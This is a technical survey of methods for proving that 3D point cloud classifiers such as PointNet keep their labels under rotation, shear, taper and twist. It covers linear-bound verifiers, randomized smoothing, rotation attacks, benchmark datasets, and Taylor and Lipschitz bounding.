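# Certifying point cloud classifiers and other 3D models against rotation, shearing, tapering and twisting

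## Point clouds, the transformations, and what a certificate says

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in three-dimensional space that represents an object or a scene. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds directly, and software can sample them from the surface of a computer-drawn model. A point cloud classifier is a neural network that takes the points and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "chair" or "airplane". In the usual example, a self-driving car, the scanner may sit at a slight tilt and the object in front of it may stand at any angle. These differences should not change the label, but they often do. Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, point out that an attacker can exploit this weakness just by changing the sensor's position or orientation.

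Certification tries to prove that, for one object and one network, no rotation, shear, taper or twist within a stated range changes the predicted label. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, the first verifier to do this for point clouds, which builds on earlier work with images. Point clouds are easier than images in one respect. Rotating an image requires interpolation because the turned pixels no longer fall on the grid, whereas a rotated point simply has new coordinates. *3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) therefore drops the interpolation step.

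### What happens to the points before classification

A cloud of N points is a table of N rows and three columns, and any of the N! orders of the rows describes the same object. In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) established the preprocessing that most later work follows. They sample 1,024 points from the surface of each model and scale the cloud to fit a unit sphere. During training they rotate each object by a random angle about its vertical axis and jitter every point with slight random noise. Lorenz and colleagues centre the cloud, scale it to the unit sphere and rotate it randomly about the vertical axis, but they mostly work with 64 points.

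Centring and scaling a point cloud before it enters the network removes the need to certify against translation and uniform scaling. Let c be the centre of the cloud and r the largest distance of any point from c, so that the normalised point is (p − c)/r. Enlarging the whole object by a factor a and shifting it by t changes the centre to ac + t and the largest distance to ar. The normalised point is then (ap + t − ac − t)/(ar) = (p − c)/r, so the network receives the same input as before.

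This argument holds only if the pipeline normalises the cloud after the shift, because the invariance comes from the pipeline and not from the network. Pérez and colleagues shift clouds that they have already normalised, and they find PointNet fragile. On average, they can certify it only for shifts of up to 0.07 in normalised units.

Normalisation does not remove a rotation, because the centre rotates with the points and r stays the same. The random rotation in training shows the network many upright orientations of each object, which makes a stable prediction more likely but does not prove that the prediction is stable for any particular object.

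### PointNet as verifiers use it

Most certification work targets PointNet, partly because it is simple and partly because more complex networks build on it. The version that Lorenz and colleagues verify has three stages.

The network first processes each point separately, using the same five fully connected layers with the same weights for every point. These layers have widths 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024, and they turn the point's three coordinates into 1,024 numbers, its features. Each layer consists of a linear map, a batch normalisation (at test time a fixed rescaling, so linear too) and a ReLU, the function max(0, v), which replaces negative values with zero.

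The network then applies global max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each of the 1,024 features over all the points and discards the rest. For example, three points with two features each, (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4), give a pooled result of (0.7, 0.9). The order of the points does not affect this result, so the network can handle an unordered set.

Two more hidden layers, of widths 512 and 256, and a final layer turn the 1,024 pooled numbers into one score per class. The highest score gives the label. The original PointNet also contained T-Nets, small sub-networks that predict a matrix and multiply the points or features by it. The verified version leaves them out, for reasons given below in the discussion of the network's layers.

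The third point in the toy example contributes nothing, so deleting it would not change the answer. Qi and colleagues call the points that do contribute critical points, and there is at most one for each of the 1,024 features. PointNet therefore tolerates missing data well. Removing half the points lowered accuracy by only 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on which ones they removed. We should not expect the same tolerance of rotation, because a rotation moves every point, including the critical ones.

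### The four transformations

The formulas below apply to each point (x, y, z) separately, with z as the vertical axis. The last column shows the result of applying each formula to the point (0.6, 0.2, 0.5).

| Transformation | New position | Parameter | (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about z | (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z) | θ = 30° | (0.420, 0.473, 0.5) |
| Shear | (x + θ1·z, y + θ2·z, z) | θ1 = 0.1, θ2 = −0.1 | (0.65, 0.15, 0.5) |
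| Twist | (x cos(θz) − y sin(θz), x sin(θz) + y cos(θz), z) | θ = 20° | (0.556, 0.301, 0.5) |
| Taper, as in TPC | (x·s, y·s, z) with s = 1 + θ·z | θ = 0.2 | (0.66, 0.22, 0.5) |
| Taper, as in 3DCertify | (x·s, y·s, z) with s = 1 + θ2·z + θ1²·z/2 | θ1 = θ2 = 0.2 | (0.666, 0.222, 0.5) |

Rotation about z turns the object in place. Rotations about x or y have the same form with the coordinates exchanged. Chains of two or three such rotations are much harder to certify, for reasons given in a later section.

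A shear shifts each horizontal slice sideways in proportion to its height, like a stack of cards pushed into a slant. It has two parameters, one for each horizontal direction.

A twist by θ rotates each point by θ times its height. The example point sits at height 0.5, so a twist of 20° turns it by 10°. A point at height −0.5 turns by 10° the other way, and one at height 0 does not move. Heights in a cloud inside the unit sphere lie between −1 and 1, so no point turns by more than θ, but the top and bottom can turn by up to 2θ relative to each other.

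Tapering widens the object at one end and narrows it at the other. Two slightly different formulas are in use. 3DCertify's version, which Pérez and colleagues also adopt, has two parameters, θ1 and θ2, but they affect the result only through the sum θ2 + θ1²/2. Setting θ equal to this sum gives TPC's formula, so the second parameter creates no new shapes, but it does change the range. If both parameters run from −0.2 to 0.2, θ runs from −0.2 to 0.22, and at ±0.5 it would run from −0.5 to 0.625. A 3DCertify proof for "taper ±0.2" therefore covers slightly more than a TPC certificate with the same label.

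3DCertify defines the transformation as acting on the network's input, after normalisation. The order makes no difference for rotation, but a shear or taper can push points outside the unit sphere. For example, a shear of θ1 = 0.1 moves (0.6, 0, 0.8), which lies on the sphere, to (0.68, 0, 0.8), about 1.05 from the origin. The certificate applies to the transformed cloud, which is not rescaled.

### The statement that a certificate proves

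Write h for the classifier, P for the cloud and f(P, θ) for the cloud after the transformation with parameter θ. The certification goal is then

h(f(P, θ)) = h(P) for every θ in the stated range.

A certificate means that the predicted class is unchanged for all parameters in a given range. The range may be an interval of angles. With several parameters, 3DCertify uses a box, in which each parameter has its own lower and upper limit. Chu and colleagues certify shear over a disc, which limits the length of the vector formed by the two shear parameters.

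A rotation certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for all angles in a range. Even the range from 0° to 1° contains infinitely many angles, so testing individual angles cannot prove this. If 10,000 tested angles leave the label unchanged, the claim is plausible, but one bad angle between two tested ones would still refute it. The guarantee also applies only to one object, one network, one family of transformations and one range, so a proof for one airplane does not carry over to the next airplane in the test set.

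Verifiers for ordinary networks mostly follow three steps, which Lorenz and colleagues set out. The verifier first encloses all inputs that the transformation can produce in a simple convex shape. It then passes this shape through the network, layer by layer, to get a shape that contains all possible outputs. Finally, it checks whether the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that output shape.

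A method of this kind is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Its shapes must contain every possible outcome, but they may contain more. A method is exact if it settles every case, so a failure to certify means that a damaging parameter exists. A sound method that is not exact may also fail to certify because its enclosure is too loose, which leaves the question open. A low certified figure alone therefore does not show whether the network is fragile or the verifier is weak.

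Exact methods are limited to small networks. They have to consider both on and off for every ReLU whose input could have either sign, so the number of combinations can double with each one. PointNet with 64 points has 1,344 ReLUs per point and 768 after the pooling, or 86,784 in total. With 1,024 points the total is about 1.4 million. Lorenz and colleagues therefore describe exact verification of point cloud models as out of reach and settle for a sound method. Pérez and colleagues call 3DCertify an exact verification approach, but by "exact" they apparently mean that it involves no random sampling.

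### Carrying linear bounds through a ReLU network

3DCertify uses an existing verifier for the propagation step, usually DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). For every neuron, DeepPoly stores a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of earlier neurons, along with a numerical lower and upper bound. In a linear layer, both functions equal the layer's own formula, so they are exact. For a ReLU whose input v lies between l and u, the output is exactly 0 if u ≤ 0 and exactly v if l ≥ 0. If l < 0 < u, DeepPoly bounds the output above by the line u(v − l)/(u − l) and below by either 0 or v, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Only this last case loses precision. To find a neuron's numerical bounds, DeepPoly works backwards through the network, replacing each neuron in the formula with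 its lower or upper function, depending on the sign of the weight, until only the inputs remain. In 3DCertify, the coordinates of the transformed points also have linear bounds in the angle θ, so the substitution can continue down to θ. This gives a linear lower bound on the gap between the correct class and a rival, and the proof is complete if that bound stays above zero over the whole range of θ for every rival.

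Singh and colleagues use a tiny network to show why the linear functions are useful. It has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two output scores. The analysis places the first score between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove which class wins. Applying backward substitution to the first score minus the second gives a range of 1 to 4, so the first class always wins. The separate ranges are less precise because they allow the first score to be at its lowest while the second is at its highest, which no single input produces.

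*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) calls this family of methods LiRPA, for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, and extends it from simple layered networks to general computational graphs. Lorenz and colleagues also ran 3DCertify with the software from that paper. For rotations of ±1° about the vertical, it certified 95.7% of objects, compared with 97.8% for DeepPoly. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) still describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used certifiers of its kind, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applies the same backward substitution to networks for data transmission. The technique handles max pooling over many points poorly, as the section on the network's layers explains.

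### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

The methods in the last few paragraphs are all deterministic. The verifier gives the same answer every time it runs, and its certificates are certain to hold as long as the software accounts for rounding errors, which DeepPoly does and some earlier verifiers did not.

Randomized smoothing, the basis of TPC and 3DeformRS, classifies many randomly changed copies of an input, takes the majority answer and derives a guarantee from how large the majority is. Because the method estimates the majority from a finite sample, there is a small chance that it issues an unjustified certificate. Chu and colleagues use a confidence level of 99.9%, and Pérez and colleagues allow the equivalent failure probability of 0.1%. This means that, for a given object, the probability of an unjustified certificate is at most 0.1%, not that one angle in a thousand breaks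 the prediction.

The second and arguably bigger difference is that the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes the majority vote over many copies of the input, and not to the network inside it. Anyone relying on the certificate has to deploy the smoothed version and run the network many times for each prediction.

### Certified ratio and certified accuracy

Two easily confused measures summarize results over a test set. The certified ratio is the share of correctly classified objects that are proved robust. Certified accuracy is the share of all test objects that are both correctly classified and proved robust.

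If network A classifies 85 of 100 objects correctly and the verifier proves 80 of those robust, its certified ratio is 80/85, or 94.1%, and its certified accuracy is 80/100, or 80%. Network B classifies only 60 of the 100 correctly, and the verifier proves 59 of those robust. Its certified ratio is higher, at 98.3%, but its certified accuracy is only 59%. In the extreme case, a network that answers "chair" for every object has a certified ratio of 100%, because it classifies the chairs correctly and no rotation changes its answer.

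Lorenz and colleagues report the certified ratio and Chu and colleagues prefer certified accuracy, so the same result can appear as two different numbers. For rotations of ±60° about the vertical, 3DCertify has a certified ratio of 95.7%, which Chu and colleagues convert to a certified accuracy of 81.0%. The conversion deserves some caution. Lorenz and colleagues used 100 random test objects, and their percentages for the four transformations all fit a denominator of 92 (95.7% is 88 out of 92), which strongly suggests that the network classified 92 of the 100 correctly. Certified accuracy on those objects would then be 88%. The 81.0% figure implies a network accuracy of about 85%, presumably measured on other objects, which matters for the later comparison of the two methods. With so few objects, each one also changes the ratio by more than a percentage point.

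### The datasets

ModelNet40, the standard benchmark, has 12,311 computer-drawn models in 40 categories, 2,468 of them for testing. It comes from the ModelNet collection that Wu, Song and colleagues built for *3D ShapeNets* (2014). ScanObjectNN, which Uy, Pham and colleagues introduced in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (2019), has 2,902 objects in 15 categories, taken from scans of real rooms, with clutter and missing parts. ShapeNet-Part has 16,881 shapes in 16 categories, with 50 kinds of labelled parts. It is used for part segmentation, where the network labels every point (as part of a wing or a chair leg, for example) instead of the whole object.

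Nearly all the deterministic proofs for classification use ModelNet40, whose objects are complete and free of noise. Uy and colleagues trained six networks on ModelNet40 and tested them on ScanObjectNN's real scans from the 11 categories the datasets share, and none reached 50% accuracy. PointNet's accuracy was 89.2% on ModelNet40 but 42.3% on the cleanest version of the scans. A proof that a complete computer-drawn chair keeps its label through 60° of rotation applies only to that chair, whereas a scanner in a furnished room may capture only half of a chair.

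## What attacks and rotated test sets show

Testing a classifier on rotated objects takes much less computation than proving that it is robust. An attack searches a stated range of transformations for one that changes the label. If it finds one for a particular object, no sound method can certify that object for that range, because the object is not robust there. If it finds nothing, either the object is robust or the search missed a transformation that changes the label, and we can't tell which.

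Over a test set, an attack therefore gives an upper bound on the share of objects that are robust, and a verifier gives a lower bound. Suppose a network classifies 100 objects correctly, an attack within ±5° breaks 30 of them, and a verifier proves 50 others robust. The robust share of those 100 lies between 50% and 70%. The other 20 objects are undecided, and a better attack or a tighter verifier could narrow the range.

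An attack can be compared with a certificate only if both use the same network, objects and transformations. An attack that needs 8° doesn't count against a certificate for ±5°, but one that succeeds within ±3° does. With randomized smoothing, the attack also has to fool the smoothed classifier, not just the network inside it.

### The isometry attacks

Certification papers most prominently cite the attack results of Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) in *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*. An isometry is a map that preserves distances, such as a rotation or a reflection. They attacked four networks: PointNet, PointNet++ (which applies PointNet to nested neighbourhoods of points), DGCNN (which links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph) and RS-CNN (which learns from the geometric relations between nearby points). They retrained all four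 on clouds of 2,048 points, with random rotation about the vertical axis, scaling, shifting and jitter. The data were ModelNet40 and a 16-class part of ShapeNet. Each evaluation used 2,000 clouds and excluded those the network misclassified before any attack.

Their first attack, Thompson Sampling Isometry or TSI, needs only the network's outputs. A rotation has three angles, one per axis, and the attacker chooses a range for them, say ±180°. TSI divides the resulting cube of angles into cells, 4 × 4 × 4 in most experiments. For each cell it keeps a beta distribution, initially flat, that estimates how often rotations from that cell fool the network. On each attempt, TSI draws a random number from every cell's distribution, picks the cell with the highest draw, and samples three angles inside it. It then rotates the cloud, checks the label and updates that cell's distribution. The distributions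 carry over from one object to the next, so TSI increasingly samples from cells that worked on earlier objects.

With the full ±180° range, TSI needs almost no learning to succeed. A single attempt fooled PointNet on 92.7% of ModelNet40 objects and the other three networks on 80% to 86%. Ten attempts raised the rates to between 95.7% and 98.3%. These networks were trained only on upright objects, so their failure on a chair lying on its side is not very surprising.

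The second attack, Combined Targeted Restricted Isometry or CTRI, needs access to the network's weights. It starts from the best rotation that TSI found and then changes all nine entries of the 3 × 3 matrix A by gradient descent. The quantity it reduces is

σ(AᵀA − I) + λ·g,

where g is the gap between the highest score among the other classes and the score of a chosen wrong class (the runner-up in the original prediction). The first term is the spectral norm, or largest singular value, of AᵀA − I. It is zero for any rotation or reflection, and otherwise equals the largest relative change in squared length that A causes in any direction. CTRI therefore prefers matrices close to a rotation but does not insist on one. It stops as soon as the label changes. With up to 1,000 gradient steps, it fooled the four networks on 98.9% to 100% of ModelNet40 objects.

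Zhao and colleagues also report that clouds made to fool one network fool another 80.6% to 95.8% of the time. These rates are weak evidence of a shared weakness in the networks' geometry, because one TSI attempt, which is close to a random rotation, does nearly as well. The transferred clouds never outperformed that single attempt by more than ten percentage points, and in one pairing they did slightly worse.

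### The ±2.81° figure

Results for large rotations are of little use in judging a certificate for a few degrees, so the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues narrowed the range of angles is more useful. They attacked PointNet on ModelNet40 with up to 100 TSI attempts per object and 1,000 CTRI steps. The last column, derived from the TSI rate, gives the highest certified ratio that any sound method could reach on that network for pure rotations, up to sampling differences between test objects.

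| Limit on each of the three angles | TSI, pure rotation | CTRI, rotation then deformation | Ceiling for rotation certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±45° | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| ±22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| ±11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% | 30.5% |
| ±5.6° | 18.0% | 98.2% | 82.0% |
| ±2.8° | 5.5% | 95.5% | 94.5% |

In the table by Zhao and colleagues, the pure-rotation attack succeeded on only 5.5% of objects. The 95.5% success rate belongs to CTRI, whose final matrix is generally not a rotation. In their 3DCertify paper, Lorenz and colleagues mistakenly report that 3D rotations reach a 95% attack success rate with angles as small as ±2.81°, and they infer that nobody could certify the same model beyond such small angles. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract by Zhao and colleagues also describes the 95% as success "within an imperceptible rotation range".

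The range limits only the starting rotation. The later gradient steps have no limit on the angle and only a mild penalty on stretching. At ±2.81°, the penalty term averaged 0.356 over the objects that CTRI deformed. A value that size means the matrix lengthens some direction by about 16% or shortens it by about 20%. The largest value was 2.6, which corresponds to nearly doubling a length. Three rotations of 2.81° about perpendicular axes move a point on the unit sphere by at most about 0.085, while a 16% stretch can move it by 0.16. So most of the attack's effect comes from the deformation rather than the rotation.

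Chu and colleagues offer a different kind of certificate, which covers all matrices within a set distance of the identity, including slight stretches as well as slight rotations. An attack like CTRI would be the natural way to test it.

### Why the attack and the certificate do not contradict each other

3DCertify has a certified ratio of 58.7% for rotations of ±5° about each of three axes. If 95% of objects were misclassified under rotations of ±2.81°, the certified ratio at ±5° could be at most 5% on the same network, so 58.7% would be impossible. The correct figure gives an upper limit of 82% at ±5.6°, which is consistent with 58.7%.

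The comparison would still be loose, because the two groups used different networks and training recipes. Lorenz and colleagues certified a PointNet without T-Nets that reads 64 points, whereas Zhao and colleagues attacked a PointNet that reads 2,048, presumably with the T-Nets of the original design. An attack on one network does not bound the robustness of another, so even a real 95% would not have contradicted the certificate. Lorenz and colleagues themselves limit their inference to "the same model".

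The 58.7% corresponds to 54 of the 92 objects that the network probably classified correctly, which leaves 38 uncertified. A pure-rotation attack on the same 64-point network would show how many of the 38 are fragile and how many are robust but the verifier failed to certify. TSI broke 18% of objects at ±5.6°, which suggests that the verifier accounts for a good part of the gap. But TSI is a fairly weak search that tries 100 semi-random combinations of three angles without using gradients, so the true share of fragile objects could be well above 18%.

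### When an attack fails

Wang, Yang and Tao (2022), in *ART-Point*, noticed that CTRI does not keep the matrix a pure rotation and built a gradient attack that does, by changing the three rotation angles directly. For rotation about the vertical axis, the slope of the loss L with respect to the angle is the sum over all points of −y·∂L/∂x + x·∂L/∂y. The other two axes have the same form with the coordinates exchanged. The attack starts from a random orientation and takes ten steps. Each step turns the object by 0.01 radians, about 0.6°, about the axis with the steepest slope, in the direction that raises the loss.

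Wang and colleagues report success rates of 98.5% to 99.5% on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, ahead of both TSI and CTRI, but their figures for these older attacks match the ones Zhao and colleagues gave for just two TSI attempts and seven CTRI steps. With 1,000 steps, CTRI had reached 100%, 98.9% and 99.5% on the same three networks, which is level with Wang and colleagues' attack or slightly better. Their ten steps of 0.6° turn the object by only about 6° in total, so the random starting orientation probably accounts for most of the success, much as it does for TSI.

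They also used the attack for training. They stored the harmful angles by class, since an angle that fools the network on one bench tends to work on other benches, and retrained each network on objects rotated by those angles. The attack's success rate fell to between 6.6% and 12.8%. This does not establish a certified ratio of around 90% for any rotation, because the attack did less harm to the retrained networks than random rotation did. PointNet scored 85.6% on attacked objects and 84.3% on randomly rotated ones, PointNet++ scored 90.1% and 87.5%, and DGCNN scored 91.5% and 90.5%. A search for the worst rotation should do at least as much harm as a random rotation. It probably did less here because the networks had trained on the kind of rotation that this attack produces, so the attack no longer led to their weak spots. For comparison, the attack cut the accuracy of a PointNet trained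 on ordinary random rotations from 74.4% to 55.6%.

Zhao and colleagues had also tried to defend PointNet by rotating each training object at random with probability p. They trained the model 15 times for each value of p. With p between 0.1 and 0.3, accuracy stayed near 90% and TSI's success rate fell to around 80%. With p = 1, average accuracy dropped to 69.5%. CTRI's success rate stayed high throughout, as expected of an attack that does not rely on rotation alone.

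### Small accidental rotations

Scans can be slightly rotated without any attack, because of equipment offset, unstable mounts or measurement errors. In *Rotation Perturbation Robustness in Point Cloud Analysis*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied such rotations by turning each test object by random angles between 0° and 30°. PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 was 65.8%, compared with the roughly 89% usually reported for upright objects. PointNet++ reached 65.5% and DGCNN 80.6%.

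Adding rotations from the same range to the training data brought PointNet up to 86.7% and DGCNN to 88.7%. RIConv++, which uses only distances and angles that rotation doesn't change, scored 88.2%. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary network to imitate some of RIConv++'s internal features, then discarded RIConv++, and their network scored 89.6%. That is about one point better than DGCNN with augmentation on clean computer models. The gap is wider on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, 81.8% against 78.0%.

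These are averages over one random rotation per object, and they look far milder than the attack results. PointNet gets about two thirds of randomly tilted objects right, yet TSI fooled it on 98.2% of objects at ±22.5°. The set-ups differ, but most of the contrast comes from the number of tries, because a hundred tries will usually find a bad orientation that one random tilt would often miss. The average is the better guide to how often a crooked sensor will cause errors, but the attack results are the relevant comparison for a certificate, which concerns the worst case.

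### Invariance built in and invariance trained in

Standard networks trained on rotated objects can come close to the accuracy of a rotation-invariant network like RIConv++, which raises the question of whether the special design is still worth having. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2027) compares five standard architectures (PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, PointMLP and PointTransformer), three rotation-invariant ones (RIConv, RIConv++ and RISurConv) and two equivariant ones (VN-PointNet and VN-DGCNN), whose internal features turn with the object. The benchmark uses only seven to ten classes from each of five datasets, including ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. It excludes bottles, vases and cones, which look almost the same after a turn about the vertical axis.

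To isolate the effect of the architecture, they trained every network in the ordinary way and measured how much its embedding, the vector passed to the final classification layer, changes as the object turns or gets noisier. For rotation, they measured the drop in cosine similarity between 80° and 120°. On ModelNet40, for turns about the vertical, the drop was 0.259 for PointNet and 0.169 for DGCNN, but indistinguishable from zero for RIConv and RIConv++. But under noise, the RIConv++ embedding drifted by 0.537, compared with 0.143 for PointNet and 0.105 for DGCNN, and the rotation-invariant networks were among the most fragile in four of the five datasets.

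To see what training can add, they left the architectures unchanged and added a loss term that penalizes differences between the embedding of an object and that of a rotated, noisy or partly hidden copy. They trained all ten networks with and without this term on ModelNet40, using three random seeds each, and tested them on ModelNet40-C, a separate benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption. With the term, RIConv++ and the best standard networks performed about equally well. Mean accuracy on corrupted objects across the seeds was 82.1% for RIConv++ and 82.3% for PointNet++. The best standard network changed with the seed, so the single-run rankings in other papers are somewhat suspect. The gains were almost entirely on objects with hidden or missing surfaces. The term did not help with rotation on average (accuracy fell by 1.3 points), probably because the ordinary training already included fairly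 wide rotations.

The experiment most relevant to certification retrained the five standard networks, one run each, with rotations of up to ±270° about every axis. It then turned 300 test objects in steps of 10° through a full circle, about each of the three axes and about a random one, which gives 144 combinations of axis and angle. Each standard network was about equally accurate at every angle but consistently less accurate than RIConv++. PointMLP trailed it by 3.7 points on average and PointNet by 9.1. PointNet++ was already 10.3 points behind at zero rotation, so the remaining gap is mostly a general loss of accuracy from training on a wider range of rotations. With that training, DGCNN's accuracy on unrotated objects fell from 95.0% to 84.7%.

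Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that built-in invariance is exact and trained invariance is only statistical. The sweep supports this for the two equivariant networks, whose accuracy was identical in all 144 cells. But the accuracy of RIConv++ ranged from 90.7% to 94.7% on the same 300 objects, so it classified at least 12 objects correctly at one orientation and incorrectly at another. Some step in its processing evidently depends on orientation. It may be the selection of a subset of points, which Xu, Liu and colleagues found can vary from run to run in networks of this type.

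For the standard networks, a flat accuracy curve also doesn't determine worst-case accuracy. A network that is 85% accurate at every angle may classify the same 85% of objects correctly each time, or a different 85% at each angle, in which case few objects would be classified correctly at every angle. The share of objects classified correctly in all 144 cells would be an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but the benchmark reports accuracy separately for each cell. That share would not be a lower bound, because a 10° grid leaves the angles in between untested.

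## Deterministic proofs: linear bounds on the moved points

3DCertify avoids the gaps of a test grid by first enclosing every position that the points can reach over the whole range of parameters.

Write f(p, θ) for one coordinate of the point p after the transformation with parameter θ. For each coordinate, 3DCertify needs two linear functions of θ that satisfy

w₁·θ + b₁ ≤ f(p, θ) ≤ w₂·θ + b₂ for every θ in the range.

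When the transformation has several parameters, θ, w₁ and w₂ are vectors and the dots are dot products. A cloud of 64 points has 192 coordinates, so it needs 192 pairs of linear bounds.

Constant bounds are simpler than linear ones but less precise. Rotating the point (1, 1, 1) about the vertical axis by θ gives it the x-coordinate cos θ − sin θ. Over ±1°, the cosine lies between 0.99985 and 1 and the sine between −0.01745 and 0.01745, so x lies between 0.982 and 1.017. These bounds are correct but don't depend on θ, so the verifier has to allow for a cloud in which one point has turned by +1° and its neighbour by −1°, which no rotation can produce. Linear bounds express every point's position in terms of the same angle. For rotations of ±60° about the vertical, Lorenz and colleagues certified 54.3% of objects with constant bounds and 95.7% with linear ones.

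### DeepG3D: fit a line, then correct it

3DCertify can find the lines in two ways. The first, DeepG3D, is based on DeepG, a method for images from *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019). DeepG looks for the lower line that is closest to the function on average while staying below it. This is hard to solve directly because the line must stay below the function at infinitely many parameter values.

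DeepG samples a finite number of parameter values and finds the line that, at those values, stays below the function and is closest to it on average. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. The line may cross the function between the samples, so DeepG calculates a guaranteed upper limit on how far the line rises above the function and lowers the line by that amount. It finds the upper line the same way, with the signs reversed.

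Suppose DeepG3D needs a lower bound on the earlier x-coordinate, cos θ − sin θ, over the range ±90°, and samples only −60°, 0° and 60°, where the coordinate equals 1.366, 1 and −0.366. The best line under these three values is 0.5 − 0.827θ, with θ in radians. This line is not yet a valid bound, because at −90° it equals 1.799 while the true coordinate is 1.

Let v(θ) be the line minus the coordinate, so that a positive value is a violation. On a piece of the range with centre c and half-width h, v cannot exceed v(c) + G·h, where G is a limit on how steep v can be in that piece. DeepG3D gets G by evaluating the derivative of v on intervals instead of single numbers. If the resulting bound on v is too loose, it splits the piece with the highest bound and tries again. This method is called Lipschitz optimization, because functions with limited steepness are called Lipschitz.

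| Piece | v at the centre | Limit G on steepness | Limit on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90° to 90° | −0.500 | 1.827 | 2.370 |
| −90° to 0° | −0.265 | 1.827 | 1.170 |
| 0° to 90° | −0.150 | 1.173 | 0.772 |
| −90° to −45° | not needed | v falls throughout | 0.799, reached at −90° |
| −45° to 0° | −0.482 | 0.827 | −0.157 |

The derivative of v is negative between −90° and −45°, so v is largest at the left end, where it is 0.799. The other remaining pieces all have limits on v below 0.799, so the search is over. Lowering the line by 0.799 gives −0.299 − 0.827θ, which stays below the coordinate over the full ±90°. The search usually stops once the limit is within a tolerance ε of the largest violation found so far, and DeepG3D then lowers the line by that violation plus ε.

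Three samples gave a poor line. The best possible one over this range is −0.637θ, which meets the true coordinate at both ends. Balunović and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, enough samples bring the average distance within ε of the best possible one with high probability. The bound is sound for any sample because the correction step covers the entire range, so the randomness affects only how tight the line is.

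In practice, DeepG needs few samples. With 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01, it certified 96.5% of images against rotations of ±2° and scaling of ±5%, in 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, it certified 98.2%, in 46.1 seconds. With 100 samples and a looser tolerance of 0.1, it certified only 54.8%.

### What changes between images and points

The function DeepG encloses is the brightness of one pixel. DeepG calculates it by tracing the pixel back to its position in the original image, blending the four nearest pixels, and adjusting contrast and brightness. In one example by Balunović and colleagues, five sampled angles give the line 1.07 − 0.9φ for a pixel, where φ is the angle. The correction lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.9φ.

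Lorenz and colleagues replaced this function with the coordinate of a moved point and used the rest of DeepG as a black box. DeepG needs two Jacobians (matrices of partial derivatives) for each transformation. It uses the Jacobian with respect to the parameters to bound the steepness of v, and the Jacobian with respect to the point's coordinates to apply the chain rule through a sequence of transformations. For rotation about the vertical, the derivative with respect to the angle θ is (−x sin θ − y cos θ, x cos θ − y sin θ, 0), and the Jacobian with respect to the point is the rotation matrix itself.

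The blended brightness in an image is continuous, but it has kinks where the traced position moves from one group of four pixels to the next. A moved point's coordinates have no such kinks under any of the four transformations. Point clouds therefore allow a method that needs much less computation but would not work directly on images.

### Taylor3D: a formula in place of a search

DeepG3D finds the linear bounds by solving an optimization problem for every coordinate, and the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Taylor3D instead calculates the bounds from a formula. It requires a twice continuously differentiable function, meaning one whose second derivatives exist and are continuous.

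Let the parameter run from l to u, with midpoint t = (l + u)/2. Taylor's theorem gives

f(p, θ) = f(p, t) + (θ − t)·f′(p, t) + R,

R = ½·(θ − t)²·f″(p, ξ) for some ξ between t and θ.

The derivatives are with respect to the parameter. The first two terms form a straight line, the tangent at the midpoint. R is the remainder in Lagrange's form. It makes the equation exact, but the theorem does not identify ξ, which changes with θ. Taylor3D therefore lets both ξ and θ take any value in the whole range and calculates constants L and U with L ≤ R ≤ U. The two bounds are then

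lower: f(p, t) + (θ − t)·f′(p, t) + L,

upper: f(p, t) + (θ − t)·f′(p, t) + U.

With k parameters, the tangent has one slope for each parameter, and the remainder becomes

R = ½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ (θᵢ − tᵢ)(θⱼ − tⱼ) · ∂²f/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ(p, ξ).

The constants L and U come from interval arithmetic, which applies each operation to whole ranges of numbers. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. Their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. The square of an interval that contains zero starts at zero. For sine and cosine, the values at the two ends of the interval give the bounds unless a peak or trough lies between them. Every operation returns an interval that contains all possible results, so L and U are sound. They are often looser than necessary, because interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of the same variable as if they could take different values.

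### The point (1, 1, 1) turned by ±90° and by ±1°

Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the method with the point (1, 1, 1) and a rotation of ±90° about the vertical. The midpoint is t = 0. There the point has not moved, and its derivative is (−y, x, 0) = (−1, 1, 0), so the tangent for the x-coordinate is 1 − θ. The remainder is

R = ½·(−x cos ξ + y sin ξ)·θ².

Over ±90° the cosine lies in [0, 1] and the sine in [−1, 1], so the bracket lies in −[0, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 1]. The factor θ² lies in [0, π²/4]. Half their product lies in [−π²/4, π²/8], or about [−2.47, 1.23]. The calculation for the y-coordinate gives the same interval, and the z-coordinate has no remainder because it does not change.

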